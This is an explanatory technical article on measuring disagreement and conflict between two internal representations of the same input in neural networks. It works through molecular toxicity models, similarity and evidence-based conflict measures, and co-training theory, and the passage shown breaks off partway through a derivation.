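# Detecting conflicts between two internal representations of the same input in neural networks

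## What is a conflict between two internal representations?

A neural network turns its input into vectors of numbers before it produces an answer, and each vector is a representation of the input. Many networks compute more than one representation of the same input, for example because their designers supply the same object in two notations. Each way of encoding or processing the input is a view. When two views of one input support incompatible answers, they conflict, which may be a sign that the network's prediction is unreliable.

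For example, *MoltiTox* (Park and Lee, 2025) describes a model that predicts whether a chemical compound is toxic. One branch is a graph neural network (GNN), which takes the molecule as a graph, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, and computes a representation of each node by repeatedly combining it with those of its neighbours. Another branch takes the molecule as a SMILES string, which writes it as a line of text, and processes it with a Transformer, the architecture behind most language models. In Park and Lee's example, Oc1c(I)cc(Cl)c2cccnc12, letters stand for atoms, lower case marks atoms in aromatic rings, and matching digits show where a ring closes.

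Suppose the graph branch gives this compound a 0.9 probability of being toxic and the SMILES branch gives it 0.1. These numbers are invented, but Park and Lee did train and test each branch separately before joining them, so each can make its own prediction. The branches' overall performance does not settle which prediction to believe, because it is nearly the same. On Tox21, a public collection of 7,831 compounds with yes-or-no results for twelve laboratory toxicity tests, the SMILES branch reached an average AUROC of 0.811 and the graph branch 0.805. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Here the positives are toxic compounds. For a warning signal, such as disagreement between two branches, the positives are the model's errors, so AUROC is the probability that the signal is higher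 for a random error than for a random correct prediction.

Knowing that each branch is calibrated, meaning that its predictions are right as often as its stated confidence implies, doesn't help much either. Among the molecules to which the graph branch assigns 0.9 and the SMILES branch 0.1, the fraction that is toxic cannot be both 0.9 and 0.1. At least one branch must therefore be badly miscalibrated on this group, even if both are well calibrated over the whole collection. The disagreement provides information that neither branch's confidence provides alone. A laboratory could use it for selective prediction, which means answering only the cases that a reliability score accepts. It would rely on the model where the branches roughly agree and test the remaining compounds by experiment. If the branches agree on 800 of 1,000 compounds, the coverage, or share answered, is 80%.

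Disagreement is any measured difference between what two views indicate about an input. A conflict is a disagreement in which both views carry substantial evidence for incompatible answers. If the SMILES branch had returned 0.5 because it found little evidence, the branches would disagree but not conflict. *MOLAR* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into a molecular model with a graph branch and a text branch. Each branch scores every class, and a score near zero means that the branch has little evidence either way. The conflict measure is above zero only when the two sets of scores point in opposite directions overall, and it grows with the strength of both. The model adds the scores to make its prediction, so a conflict cannot be detected from the prediction alone. For example, graph evidence of +2 for "toxic" and text evidence of −2 sum to zero, as do the scores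 of two branches with no evidence.

### Where two views come from

Disagreement between two representations is informative only to the extent that they can fail separately, which depends on what they have in common. A shared error, where both are wrong in the same way, produces no disagreement.

| Pair of views | What the views share | What can make them differ |
|---|---|---|
| Two encodings of the input | The underlying record and usually the training labels | Notation, architecture, learned weights |
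| Two branches of one network | The training run, and often information exchanged between branches | Architecture and the weights specific to each branch |
| Two random passes | The input and all the weights | Random masking or dropout |
| Two depths of one network | All computation up to the shallower depth | The layers in between |
| An internal probe and the output | All computation up to the layer that the probe reads | The layers above it, and the probe's own training |

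Two encodings often come from a single record, even though they look like the most independent kind of pair. For MoltiTox, Park and Lee generated molecular graphs from SMILES strings with RDKit, a chemistry software library. A wrong atom in the string becomes a wrong atom in the graph, so the two branches can agree about a molecule other than the one tested. Wang and colleagues also construct their graphs from SMILES, while their text view consists of rule-based descriptions of the molecule. MoltiTox also has a branch for carbon-13 NMR spectra, which are laboratory measurements of the surroundings of a molecule's carbon atoms. Even this branch depends on the SMILES string, because Park and Lee looked up the spectra by an identifier computed from it, so a wrong string could fetch the spectrum of the wrong compound. They also found spectra for only 2,851 of their 7,823 usable compounds.

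Branches of one network can lose independence during training. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *Dual-view Molecule Pre-training*, train a GNN and a Transformer with an objective that draws their representations of the same molecule together. *Multi-Modal Fusion Frameworks of Subgraph-Optimized Graph Autoencoder for Molecular Property Prediction* describes a dual-tower model whose graph and SMILES branches use each other's features through cross-attention. Agreement between such branches is weaker confirmation than agreement between two separately trained networks, because each branch's output already reflects some of the other's evidence. Different architectures still preserve some variety. Zhu and colleagues contrast their design with earlier work in which both views came from the same kind of model, and in their tests a GNN paired with a Transformer generally did better than two networks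 of the same type.

Wang and colleagues run a molecule through their model twice, each time randomly masking some atom features and dropping parts of the text representation. Both passes use the same weights, so a false rule that the network has learned will usually affect both. A difference between the passes shows that the prediction is sensitive to small changes in the input, but agreement is only weak evidence that the prediction is right.

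When the two representations come from different depths of one network, the deeper one is computed from the shallower one, so information lost early on is missing from both. A probe, which is a small classifier trained to read a property from a network's internal representations, likewise depends on every layer beneath the one it reads. When a probe contradicts the network's output, the probe may also be at fault. Co-training, an older method in which two classifiers label data for each other, assumes independence, which none of these pairs is guaranteed to have.

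### Why two views disagree

Wang and colleagues name three possible causes of disagreement between a graph view and a text view: a corrupted label, insufficient evidence in one view, and genuine uncertainty about the property. These causes can't be distinguished just by seeing that the two views' numbers differ, but they call for different responses.

Labels in chemistry are often wrong because large screening campaigns sacrifice accuracy for speed. Wang and colleagues train on single-dose tests, which cover about 200,000 to 340,000 molecules per task, and evaluate on slower tests that confirm activity over several concentrations. Among compounds with both measurements, the two results disagree in 26% to 82% of cases, depending on the task. Laboratories tend to retest compounds that looked active, so these shares probably overstate the error rate across the full collection. A branch with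 enough capacity can memorise a wrong label and repeat the mistake on similar molecules. If the other branch instead follows the pattern of correctly labelled neighbours, the two will disagree, and the sensible response is to suspect the label. But both branches normally train on the same labels, and if both learn the mistake, comparing them cannot reveal it.

Insufficient evidence in one view has a different origin, which depends on the notation. Zhu and colleagues show molecules that their Transformer classified correctly and their GNN did not, in which the most distant atoms lie far apart. They also show molecules with more than three rings joined together that the GNN classified correctly and the Transformer did not. Park and Lee describe mechanisms that fit both patterns. A GNN passes information from neighbour to neighbour, and signals from distant atoms can be lost on the way. SMILES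 has to cut rings open to write them on a line, which separates bonded atoms. In the string quoted above, for example, the second and twentieth characters are carbon atoms joined by a bond.

Both notations contain the information, since software can compute the graph from the string, but the branch has not extracted all of it. The cause of the conflict is therefore partly a property of the trained network, and more data or a better architecture could remove it. Until then, the representation that captures more of the information should get more weight, if anyone can tell which one that is. High confidence is an imperfect guide, because a branch that has missed a distant part of the molecule may still produce a high-confidence output.

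Real ambiguity comes from the input itself. A compound's measured activity may lie close to the threshold between "active" and "inactive", or the structure given to the model may not determine the outcome. Two ideal views would then agree, both returning a probability near 0.5. Ambiguity produces disagreement when the views weigh mixed evidence differently, for example when one branch responds mainly to a fragment associated with toxicity and the other to features associated with harmless compounds. Neither branch is necessarily faulty, and the model's output should be uncertain. Forcing the branches to agree would hide the uncertainty without reducing it. Wang and colleagues warn more generally that forced agreement can suppress useful evidence specific to one view and spread label errors from one branch to the other.

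### Conflict between features

The word "conflict" also has a narrower technical use in research on explaining neural networks. Dejl, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability*, study features that push a single neuron in opposite directions. Their example is a system that estimates the risk of a heart attack. Chest pain (x₁) raises the estimate, while pain that worsens with breathing and movement (x₂) lowers it, since such pain is less likely to come from the heart. One neuron computes

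output = max(0, 0.9·x₁ − x₂).

With both symptoms present, x₁ = x₂ = 1 and the output is 0. Removing x₂ raises the output to 0.9, and removing x₁ as well returns it to 0. Dejl and colleagues say that one set of features counteracts another when the change it causes has the opposite sign to the change caused by the other set alone. Their criterion is a negative ratio between the two changes. Here x₂ changes the output by −0.9 and x₁ alone changes it by +0.9, so the ratio is −1. Two sets conflict if either counteracts the other, and the size of the conflict is the smaller of the two opposed changes in magnitude, which is 0.9 in this case.

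Standard gradient-based explanation methods measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. They give both symptoms an importance of zero because the neuron is off and tiny changes leave it off. Dejl and colleagues propose Conflict-Aware Feature-wise Explanations (CAFE), a method that keeps separate positive and negative totals for each feature as it works through the network. A constant between 0 and 1 sets how much the cancelled effects count. CAFE also computes a conflict score for the whole input. The score is the smaller of the total positive and total negative contributions, so it is high only when both are large.

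Feature conflicts are common. Dejl and colleagues estimated their prevalence from the share of neurons that were inactive despite receiving non-zero inputs. The averages were 49% in simple feed-forward networks and 30% in Transformers for tabular data. A feature conflict alone is therefore little evidence of a problem, since combining evidence for and against an answer is part of how a network computes an ordinary correct one. A conflict between views is a disagreement between two representations or predictions that each bear on the whole question. Each branch of a toxicity model may contain thousands of cancelling features while the two branches agree about the molecule.

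The two notions overlap where a network combines its views, and one experiment by Dejl and colleagues comes close to that case. They trained an image classifier on pairs of handwritten digits, one above the other, with both digits correlated with the label. When they replaced the lower digit with a random one, so that the two digits could indicate different labels, the conflict score tended to rise. They also tried replacing the lower digit with a picture of clothing. The classifier's largest output score fell by a similar amount in both tests, but the rise in conflict was characteristic of the random digit, which was familiar to the classifier and could support a different label, and not of the unfamiliar clothing. Dejl and colleagues call this part of their work exploratory, and it used small, artificial data sets.

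### An early version of the idea

Researchers used agreement between parts of a network as a training signal long before they applied it to molecules. *Self-organizing neural network that discovers surfaces in random-dot stereograms* (Becker and Hinton, *Nature*, January 1992) describes how a network could learn about depth from unlabelled data. A random-dot stereogram is a pair of dot patterns, one for each eye, in which depth appears only as a small horizontal shift between the patterns. Becker and Hinton gave neighbouring patches of the image pair to separate small modules and trained the modules to produce outputs that agreed. The dots were random from patch to patch, and depth was the only property neighbouring patches shared, so the modules could agree only by learning to extract it.

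These modules received different parts of one scene, whereas two encodings of a molecule each describe the whole molecule. Both cases still assume that the two inputs have a common cause and that whatever the outputs agree on reflects it. In a follow-up, *Learning to Make Coherent Predictions in Domains with Discontinuities*, Becker and Hinton explain why minimising the squared difference between two outputs is not enough. The modules usually settle on the same constant, so they agree perfectly but convey nothing about the input. Becker and Hinton instead rewarded outputs that differ little relative to how much they vary from one input to the next.

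The follow-up is also an early example of treating disagreement as a warning. Neighbouring patches no longer share a cause where one surface ends and another begins at a different depth. Becker and Hinton compared the depth a module computed from its own patch with the depth predicted from the surrounding patches, and treated a large discrepancy as probable evidence of such a break. The network became quite good at rejecting these cases, but this improved its depth predictions only modestly. They got better results by keeping the cases and training several specialised predictors, each suited to a break in a particular place, so that a discrepancy became a reason to change how depth was predicted.

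## How is the disagreement between two views measured?

Becker and Hinton could subtract one depth estimate from another because both were estimates of the same quantity. Two branches of a molecular model can be compared in more ways, because each may have a prediction, an internal representation behind the prediction and, in some designs, an explicit amount of evidence. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) uses the term "functional" for measures that compare outputs and "representational" for those that compare the activations of intermediate layers. Measures of evidence come from a separate literature on combining uncertain sources.

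A measure of conflict should distinguish two views that contradict each other from two views that are both uncertain. Averaging their probabilities can't do this. Suppose the graph view of a compound gives probabilities of 0.9 for "toxic" and 0.1 for "harmless", while the SMILES view gives 0.2 and 0.8. The averages are 0.55 and 0.45. For another compound, both views give 0.55 and 0.45, so the averages are the same.

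### Comparing predictions

The simplest test is whether the two views favour different labels. Over many inputs this gives a disagreement rate:

rate = (inputs on which the most probable labels differ) / (all inputs)

For a single input, the rate is either 1 or 0, so the opposed pair scores 1 and the doubtful pair scores 0. But the rate ignores confidence. The nearly identical predictions (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) also score 1, while (0.51, 0.49) and (0.99, 0.01) score 0.

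The squared difference, Σ(pₖ − qₖ)², uses the probabilities themselves. It is 0.98 for the opposed pair and 0 for the doubtful pair. It also works when a model predicts a quantity such as solubility instead of class probabilities. It is weak at the extremes, where lowering a probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 barely changes it, although the event has become a hundred times less likely.

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares probabilities by their ratios:

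KL(p‖q) = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / qₖ)

Using natural logarithms, the divergence from the graph view to the SMILES view is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.8) = 1.146 nats. In the other direction, it is 1.363 nats. This asymmetry makes sense if one view serves as the reference, but is awkward if neither has priority. The divergence is infinite whenever q gives zero probability to a label that has nonzero probability under p.

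Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) avoids both problems by comparing each view with their average, m:

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

It is symmetric and lies between 0 and ln 2, or about 0.693 nats. The opposed pair scores 0.275 and the doubtful pair 0. An equivalent formula uses entropy, H(p) = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, which measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability:

JSD(p, q) = H(m) − ½ [H(p) + H(q)]

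The averaged prediction has an entropy of 0.688 nats for both compounds. For the opposed pair, 0.413 nats of this comes from uncertainty within the individual views and 0.275 from disagreement between them. For the doubtful pair, all of it comes from uncertainty within the views.

JSD therefore separates the two compounds, but a positive value does not always mean that the views conflict. The predictions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) favour the same label but have a divergence of 0.063, so a branch that is habitually overconfident will raise the score. The predictions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) have a divergence of 0.102, whether the second view has strong evidence for both labels or no evidence for either.

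### Comparing representations

Some branches make no prediction of their own, and two branches can reach the same prediction from different evidence. Comparing their representations may reveal differences that don't appear in their outputs. But the raw distance between two vectors is meaningless if the encoders, the parts of the model that compute them, use different axes.

Distance and cosine similarity can mislead when two encoders use their coordinates differently. For example, a graph encoder might use its first coordinate for a molecule's size and its second for acidity, while a SMILES encoder uses the opposite order. A large, neutral molecule is then (1, 0) for the graph encoder and (0, 1) for the SMILES encoder. These vectors contain the same information, but the distance between them is 1.41 and their cosine similarity is 0. Equal vectors can also mean different things. Training doesn't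 fix the order of the coordinates, because swapping two hidden units together with their incoming and outgoing weights leaves every output unchanged. Real encoders can also differ by rotations, by more complicated distortions and in the length of their vectors.

A common remedy is to add a learned projection to each encoder that maps its vector into a shared space. If a and b are the projected vectors, the disagreement is

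1 − cos(a, b) = 1 − (a·b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Training moves the two projections of each molecule closer together, but the projection step can achieve this by discarding information that only one encoder captured. In the extreme case, it maps every molecule to the same point, the failure Becker and Hinton found with squared differences. Low disagreement after projection may therefore result from the projection step rather than from agreement between the encoders.

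A more restrictive remedy allows only rotations and reflections, which cannot discard information. If the rows of a matrix R are the graph vectors of many molecules and the corresponding rows of R′ are their SMILES vectors, the orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the rotation or reflection Q that minimises ‖RQ − R′‖. In the example, Q swaps the two coordinates, after which the vectors coincide and their cosine is 1. Each cosine can serve as a score for one molecule, and the average over all molecules as a score for the dataset.

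Centered kernel alignment (CKA) needs no alignment of axes. For each encoder, it starts with a table of the similarities between every pair of inputs, such as the dot products of their vectors. Rotating an encoder's axes leaves its table unchanged. CKA then centres the two tables, S and S′, so that every row and column averages zero, and computes the cosine between them as if each were one long vector:

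CKA = ⟨S, S′⟩ / (‖S‖ ‖S′‖)

The CKA score is 1 when the encoders arrange the inputs in the same way up to scale. It describes the dataset as a whole. With only one molecule, each table has a single entry, which centring turns into zero, so the formula becomes 0/0. With thousands of molecules, a handful on which the encoders differ sharply will hardly change the score. CKA can therefore help a designer choose two encoders, but it cannot identify the individual molecules on which they disagree.

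Nearest neighbours do give a score for one input. For a molecule x, find the k most similar molecules in a reference collection, once with each encoder. If A(x) and B(x) are the two sets of neighbours, then

overlap = |A(x) ∩ B(x)| / k

Jaccard similarity = |A(x) ∩ B(x)| / |A(x) ∪ B(x)|

If two encoders each retrieve a molecule's 50 nearest neighbours and share 20 of them, the overlap is 0.4 and the Jaccard similarity is 20/80 = 0.25. The encoders' axes don't matter, because both scores compare sets of molecules. The scores do depend on the reference collection and on k, the number of neighbours retrieved. Neither score uses the labels, so a small overlap shows disagreement but not necessarily conflict. For example, two encoders may retrieve entirely different toxic compounds and so support the same answer.

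### How well the similarity measures work

The *ReSi* benchmark (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, ICLR 2025) compares 24 measures of representational similarity on 14 network architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. Because nobody knows the true similarity of two representations, the benchmark uses six tests in which some other fact about the models indicates what the result should be.

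Two of the tests take models that differ only in their random seed and check whether pairs with less similar representations also differ more in accuracy, or in their individual predictions. Three more use groups of models deliberately trained on different data: some with partly randomised labels, some with artificial features that leaked the label, and some with different amounts of random alteration. Representations should be more similar within a group than across groups. The last test checks whether the similarity between two layers of one network falls as the distance between them grows.

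No measure did well in every domain. Over all tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Neighbour-based measures did well on graphs, and Jaccard similarity was the best overall choice for images. The test closest to detecting conflict correlates representational similarity with the average JSD between two models' outputs. Klabunde and colleagues print these results for one model per domain, and the correlations are only moderate. For CKA, they were 0.58 for a GNN, 0.48 for the language model BERT and 0.30 for an image classifier. For Jaccard similarity, they were 0.42, 0.54 and 0.36.

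Two of the measures solve the same Procrustes problem and differ only in whether they first rescale each set of representations to a standard overall size. On the GNN, the correlation was 0.63 with rescaling and −0.18 without it. A threshold for "too different" chosen with one measure will therefore not transfer to another.

The ranking has limited bearing on conflict between views. Every score compares two models over a whole test set, so a high rank doesn't show that a measure can identify the individual inputs on which the models differ. The graph datasets involve classifying nodes in large networks rather than whole molecules. Klabunde and colleagues also tested graphs, text and images separately. They left comparisons across input types to future work, but comparing a graph encoder with a text encoder requires such a comparison.

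### Predicting disagreement from one representation

Measuring neighbour overlap requires running every encoder on every input and searching a large reference collection. In *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation*, Ma, Han and colleagues (2026) asked whether one encoder's representation is enough to predict how much other encoders' representations will differ from it. They studied six image encoders and used three in their main experiments: CLIP, trained to match images with text; DINOv2, trained on images without labels; and ViT-21K, trained to classify labelled images. These are separate networks, but a system that used all three would have three views of each image.

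Ma and colleagues compared three image encoders, CLIP, DINOv2 and ViT-21K. For each image, they found the 50 nearest neighbours in each encoder among 1.28 million training images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. They chose one encoder as the anchor and averaged its neighbour overlap with the other two. They then trained a small network to predict this average from the anchor's representation alone. On 100,000 test images, the correlation between predicted and measured overlap was 0.737 with CLIP as the anchor, 0.746 with DINOv2 and 0.708 with ViT-21K. A simpler two-layer predictor reached only 0.49 to 0.54, so the information is present in the anchor's representation but hard to extract.

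Part of this success could arise because the anchor's own neighbours help determine the quantity being predicted. Ma and colleagues therefore also used CLIP's representation to predict the overlap among DINOv2, ViT-21K and Swin-B, another of the six encoders, leaving out CLIP's neighbours. The correlation was 0.578. Encoders evidently tend to disagree on some images, and an encoder outside the comparison can partly identify which ones.

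Once the representations are available, the predictor takes about 5 milliseconds per image, compared with about 21 for the faster of two direct methods. But it became less accurate as the images differed more from its training data, and a warning may matter most on such images. On nine other datasets, the correlation ranged from 0.661 for aircraft to 0.405 for satellite images. When random noise was added to ImageNet pictures, the correlation fell from 0.726 at the lowest noise level to 0.394 at the highest.

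Ma and colleagues also compared disagreement with the errors of simple classifiers trained on CLIP's representations. They measured error with the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. Across nine datasets, the average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.18 for measured disagreement and 0.21 for predicted disagreement. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.21 means that the image with more disagreement has the larger error in about 60% of random pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

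The contrast was much sharper at the extremes of overlap. In a sample of 10,000 images, the classifiers built on the three encoders were all correct for 68.3% of images with an overlap of at least 0.40, but for only 24.1% of those with an overlap below 0.10. Requiring all three to be correct widens this gap, because classifiers whose representations diverge are less likely to be right together. Neighbour overlap may help select a small group of suspicious inputs, but the rank correlations show that it is a poor guide to ranking the rest.

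### Comparing evidence

Neither probabilities nor neighbours show whether an undecided view has balanced evidence or none. Dempster-Shafer theory, a framework for combining uncertain evidence, can express the difference because it assigns belief to sets of answers as well as to single answers. In the toxicity example, each view divides a total mass of 1 among {toxic}, {harmless} and {toxic, harmless}. Mass on the set of both answers represents ignorance. The conflict between two views is the sum of the products of their masses on incompatible sets:

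K = Σ m₁(A) · m₂(B), over all sets A and B with no answer in common

If the views put no mass on ignorance, K for the opposed pair is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. For the doubtful pair, K is 0.55 × 0.45 + 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.495, although the two views are identical.

*Practical Uses of Belief Functions* (2013) treats K as the amount of contradiction between sources and uses it to help group sensor reports that are close to one another. Martin objects in *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions* (2017) that K does not measure conflict between sources, because combining a source with an exact copy of itself generally gives a positive value. *Contradiction measures and specificity degrees of basic belief assignments* (2011) calls this internal contradiction auto-conflict. It is 0.18 for (0.9, 0.1), 0.32 for (0.2, 0.8), and 0.495 for (0.55, 0.45).

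When all the mass is on single answers, a little algebra shows how much of K is real disagreement:

K = (average auto-conflict of the two views) + ½ Σ(pₖ − qₖ)²

Without ignorance, K is a term for the views' own indecision plus half the squared difference from the comparison of predictions. This gives 0.25 + 0.49 = 0.74 for the opposed pair and 0.495 + 0 = 0.495 for the doubtful pair.

K can also be too low. Suppose a laboratory result can be toxic, irritant or harmless. One view puts half its mass on {toxic, irritant} and half on {toxic, harmless}, while the other puts all its mass on {irritant, harmless}. K is 0 because every set in one view shares an answer with every set in the other. Yet "toxic" is the only answer compatible with all the evidence in the first view, and the second view gives it no mass. Daniel and Kratochvíl (2021), in *Hidden Conflicts of Belief Functions*, study conflicts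 that remain when K is zero. One way to detect them is the degree of strong conflict in *Complementary Lipschitz continuity results for the distribution of intersections or unions* (2018). It is 1 minus the highest plausibility that the combined evidence leaves for any single answer, so it is 0.5 in this example.

To use any of this, a network needs some way of producing a mass for ignorance, which an ordinary classifier does not have. Xu, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Conflictive Multi-View Learning*, train a network for each view to output a non-negative amount of evidence eₖ for each class. Subjective logic, a formalism for opinions that include uncertainty, then converts the evidence into beliefs. With C classes and S = Σ(eₖ + 1),

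belief bₖ = eₖ / S

ignorance u = C / S

probability pₖ = bₖ + u / C

The last formula assumes that all classes are equally likely beforehand. Evidence of 17 for "toxic" and 1 for "harmless" gives beliefs of 0.85 and 0.05, ignorance of 0.1, and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Evidence of 3 for "toxic" and 15 for "harmless" gives probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 can result from ample but nearly balanced evidence, such as 10 and 8, where ignorance is 0.1, or from almost no evidence, such as 0.375 and 0.125, where ignorance is 0.8.

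Xu and colleagues define the degree of conflict between two views as

c = ½ Σ|pₖ − qₖ| × (1 − u₁)(1 − u₂)

The sum measures how far apart the predictions are, and the remaining factors are large only when both views have plenty of evidence. For the opposed pair, c = 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.567. The table compares the measures in four situations, with each view's evidence for "toxic" and "harmless" in brackets.

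| Measure | Opposed: (17, 1) and (3, 15) | Both balanced: (10, 8) twice | Both lacking evidence: (0.375, 0.125) twice | One without evidence: (17, 1) and (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of "toxic" | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.275 | 0 | 0 | 0.102 |
| K without ignorance | 0.74 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.50 |
| K with ignorance | 0.645 | 0.40 | 0.015 | 0 |
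| Degree of conflict c | 0.567 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Assigning mass to ignorance corrects K when both views lack evidence, but not when both have balanced evidence. K would still indicate conflict for a compound whose activity lies near the threshold, for example. Only c is positive for the opposed views and zero in every other column. The conflict score in MOLAR, the molecular model by Wang and colleagues, also requires evidence on both sides.

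The reliability of the degree of conflict, c, depends on the evidence that the networks learn to output. Xu and colleagues note that the true uncertainty of an input is usually unknown, so they tested their method on inputs they had corrupted. They expected a noisy view to have high uncertainty, and a view taken from the wrong class to have low uncertainty and conflict with the others. On handwritten digits with six views, altering one view visibly raised its conflict with the rest. Their system was also more accurate than five others on corrupted versions of all six datasets, for example 84.0% against 68.2% for the next best on a set of face images. But these accuracy results don't show that c detects conflicts, because the system uses c only as a penalty in training and averages the evidence at test time.

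Averaging the evidence also erases the conflict. For the opposed pair, the average of (17, 1) and (3, 15) is (10, 8), the same as for two views with balanced evidence, and ignorance stays at 0.1. Dempster's rule, the standard way to combine masses, does worse because it discards the conflicting mass K and rescales the rest. Here that reduces ignorance from 0.1 to 0.028 even though the views contradict each other. Xu and colleagues argue that conflict should increase uncertainty instead, but their own rule does so only when the added view has more ignorance than the existing one.

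Duan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Fuzzy Multi-view Learning under View Conflict*, make the related criticism that ignorance in evidential methods depends on the total evidence and the number of classes, but not on how the evidence is distributed among them. They instead give each class a membership score between 0 and 1, and the scores need not add up to 1. A view's conflict is 1 minus the cosine between its scores and those of another view, averaged over the other views. In the running example, this gives 0.65 for the opposed pair and 0 for the doubtful pair.

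A cosine ignores the length of the vectors, so the much weaker scores (0.09, 0.01) and (0.02, 0.08) also have a conflict of 0.65. To address this, Duan and colleagues separately compute an entropy-based uncertainty for each view. It exceeds 0.99 for both weak views, compared with 0.47 and 0.72 for the stronger pair. When combining the views, they give less weight to those with high uncertainty or high conflict. But with only two views, both get the same conflict score, so that score can't show which one to distrust.

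An asymmetric measure gives each view its own score. Kurle, Günnemann and van der Smagt (2018), in *Multi-Source Neural Variational Inference*, train a separate encoder for each source to output a probability distribution over a common set of hidden variables. The encoders share axes by design, so comparing their representations directly is meaningful. The conflict of source A relative to source B is

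c(A‖B) = KL(B‖A) / KL(B‖prior)

where the prior is the distribution before any evidence. The ratio works for class probabilities too. With even odds as the prior, the graph view in the opposed pair scores 7.1 and the SMILES view 3.1, while both views in the doubtful pair score 0. The graph view's score is higher because its prediction is more confident, not because it is more likely to be wrong.

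A difference in confidence can raise the ratio more than a real conflict does. If A gives (0.9, 0.1) and B gives (0.55, 0.45), both favor the same class, but the ratio is about 81 because B is close to the prior, which makes the denominator almost zero. Kurle and colleagues consider such high values desirable for redundant sources, which should be about equally certain, but recommend other measures for complementary ones. A graph and a SMILES string are redundant as records of a molecule, but their encoders extract different parts of the information, so the ratio could produce many false alarms.

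Kurle and colleagues demonstrated the measure with three simulated cameras that observed a rotating pendulum from different angles. After two rotations, they replaced one camera's output with random noise. That camera's conflict score rose markedly, and position estimates that included it got worse. The other two cameras remained in low conflict, which justified combining them and leaving the faulty one out. A model with only two views has no such majority to rely on. Kurle and colleagues caution that even with three views, it is difficult to tell whether a conflict comes from faulty data or from an unreliable encoder.

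## When does disagreement reveal an error, and when does agreement hide one?

Comparing two views can reveal an error only on inputs where one is right and the other is wrong, so the value of the comparison depends on how often both are wrong on the same input. For questions with two possible answers, we can calculate this dependence exactly by counting cases.

Let a and b be the error rates of the two views, and let s be the rate of shared error, the fraction of all inputs on which both are wrong. The first view is wrong alone on a − s of the inputs and the second on b − s. With two possible answers, these are the only inputs on which the views disagree, so

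disagreement rate = (a − s) + (b − s) = a + b − 2s

The views agree on all other inputs, and the fraction of agreed answers that are wrong is

s / (1 − disagreement rate)

Suppose the graph and SMILES views of a toxicity model each misclassify 10% of compounds.

| How the errors overlap | Shared error s | Disagreement rate | Agreed answers that are wrong | AUROC for the graph view's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
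| Independent errors | 1% | 18% | 1.2% | 0.90 |
| Half of each view's errors shared | 5% | 10% | 5.6% | 0.72 |
| All errors shared | 10% | 0% | 10% | 0.50 |

If the two views make independent errors, both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of compounds. A laboratory that accepted only agreed answers would cut its error rate from 10% to 1.2%, but would have to test 18% of the compounds itself. If the views share half their errors, the laboratory tests 10% of the compounds and still gets 5.6% of its accepted answers wrong. If they share all their errors, they never disagree, so comparing them reveals no errors. In the last column, disagreement is treated as a warning that the graph view is wrong, with ties counting as half.

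Without labels, the laboratory can observe only how often the two views disagree. Their error rates must add up to at least the disagreement rate, but that rate sets no useful upper limit on error. For example, a 10% disagreement rate could come from two views that are each wrong on 5% of inputs, but never on the same input. It could also come from two views that are each wrong on 30% of inputs and both wrong on 25%, in which case about 28% of the agreed answers are wrong.

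With three or more possible answers, two views can both be wrong and still disagree. If their error rates are a and b, both are wrong on a fraction w of inputs, and they give the same wrong answer on a fraction s, then they disagree on a fraction a + b − w − s. Having more possible answers makes it less likely that two views agree on a wrong one by chance. For example, with ten classes, if each view is wrong on 10% of inputs and the errors are independent and spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, only 0.14% of the answers they agree on would be wrong.

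Two views can make the same errors without influencing each other, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose both views are always right on 80% of compounds, and on the other 20% each guesses at random between two labels. Each view is then wrong on 10% of all compounds, and both are wrong on 5%. Half of each view's errors are therefore shared, even though the guesses are independent on each compound.

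### Co-training and the independence assumption

Co-training depends on a strict form of independence. Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, wanted to classify university web pages with only a few labelled examples. Their two views of each page were the words on it and the words in the links pointing to it. From the labelled examples, a link classifier might learn that "my advisor" usually points to a faculty member's page. It can then label new pages to train the page classifier, and the page classifier can label pages to train the link classifier.

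Blum and Mitchell assume that each view alone contains enough information to classify every example correctly. Their main theoretical result also assumes that the views are independent given the label. Among faculty pages, for instance, the words on a page must not help predict the words in links to it. The link classifier's mistakes then act as random noise in the page classifier's training labels, which a suitable learning method can average out. Under these assumptions, they show that unlabelled data can raise even a slightly useful classifier to any desired accuracy, if the task can be learned from randomly mislabelled examples. Unlabelled data may not help if the two views are always identical.

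Blum and Mitchell found independence somewhat plausible because a page and the links to it usually have different authors, but their own result gave them reason to doubt it. If the assumption held exactly, every kind of faculty page would occur with every kind of link to faculty pages, and none would occur with the other kinds of link. The unlabelled examples would then fall into two separate blocks, which real data rarely do, and a learner would need labels only to tell which block is which. Darnstaedt, Simon and Szorenyi (2011) later calculated how many labels ordinary supervised learning would need under the same assumptions, to find how much of co-training's saving in labels comes from the assumptions alone.

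Blum and Mitchell did not show how much error a measured amount of disagreement allows. Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester (2001), in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, derived such a bound. It is easiest to follow with a very large sample, where chance variation disappears. Take all the compounds that the SMILES view labels toxic, and let d be the fraction of them that the graph view labels harmless. Suppose the same comparison for compounds labelled harmless also gives less than 50% disagreement. The argument then has three steps:

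1. At least 1 − 2d of the compounds in the group are truly toxic, as Dasgupta and colleagues prove from the independence assumption.
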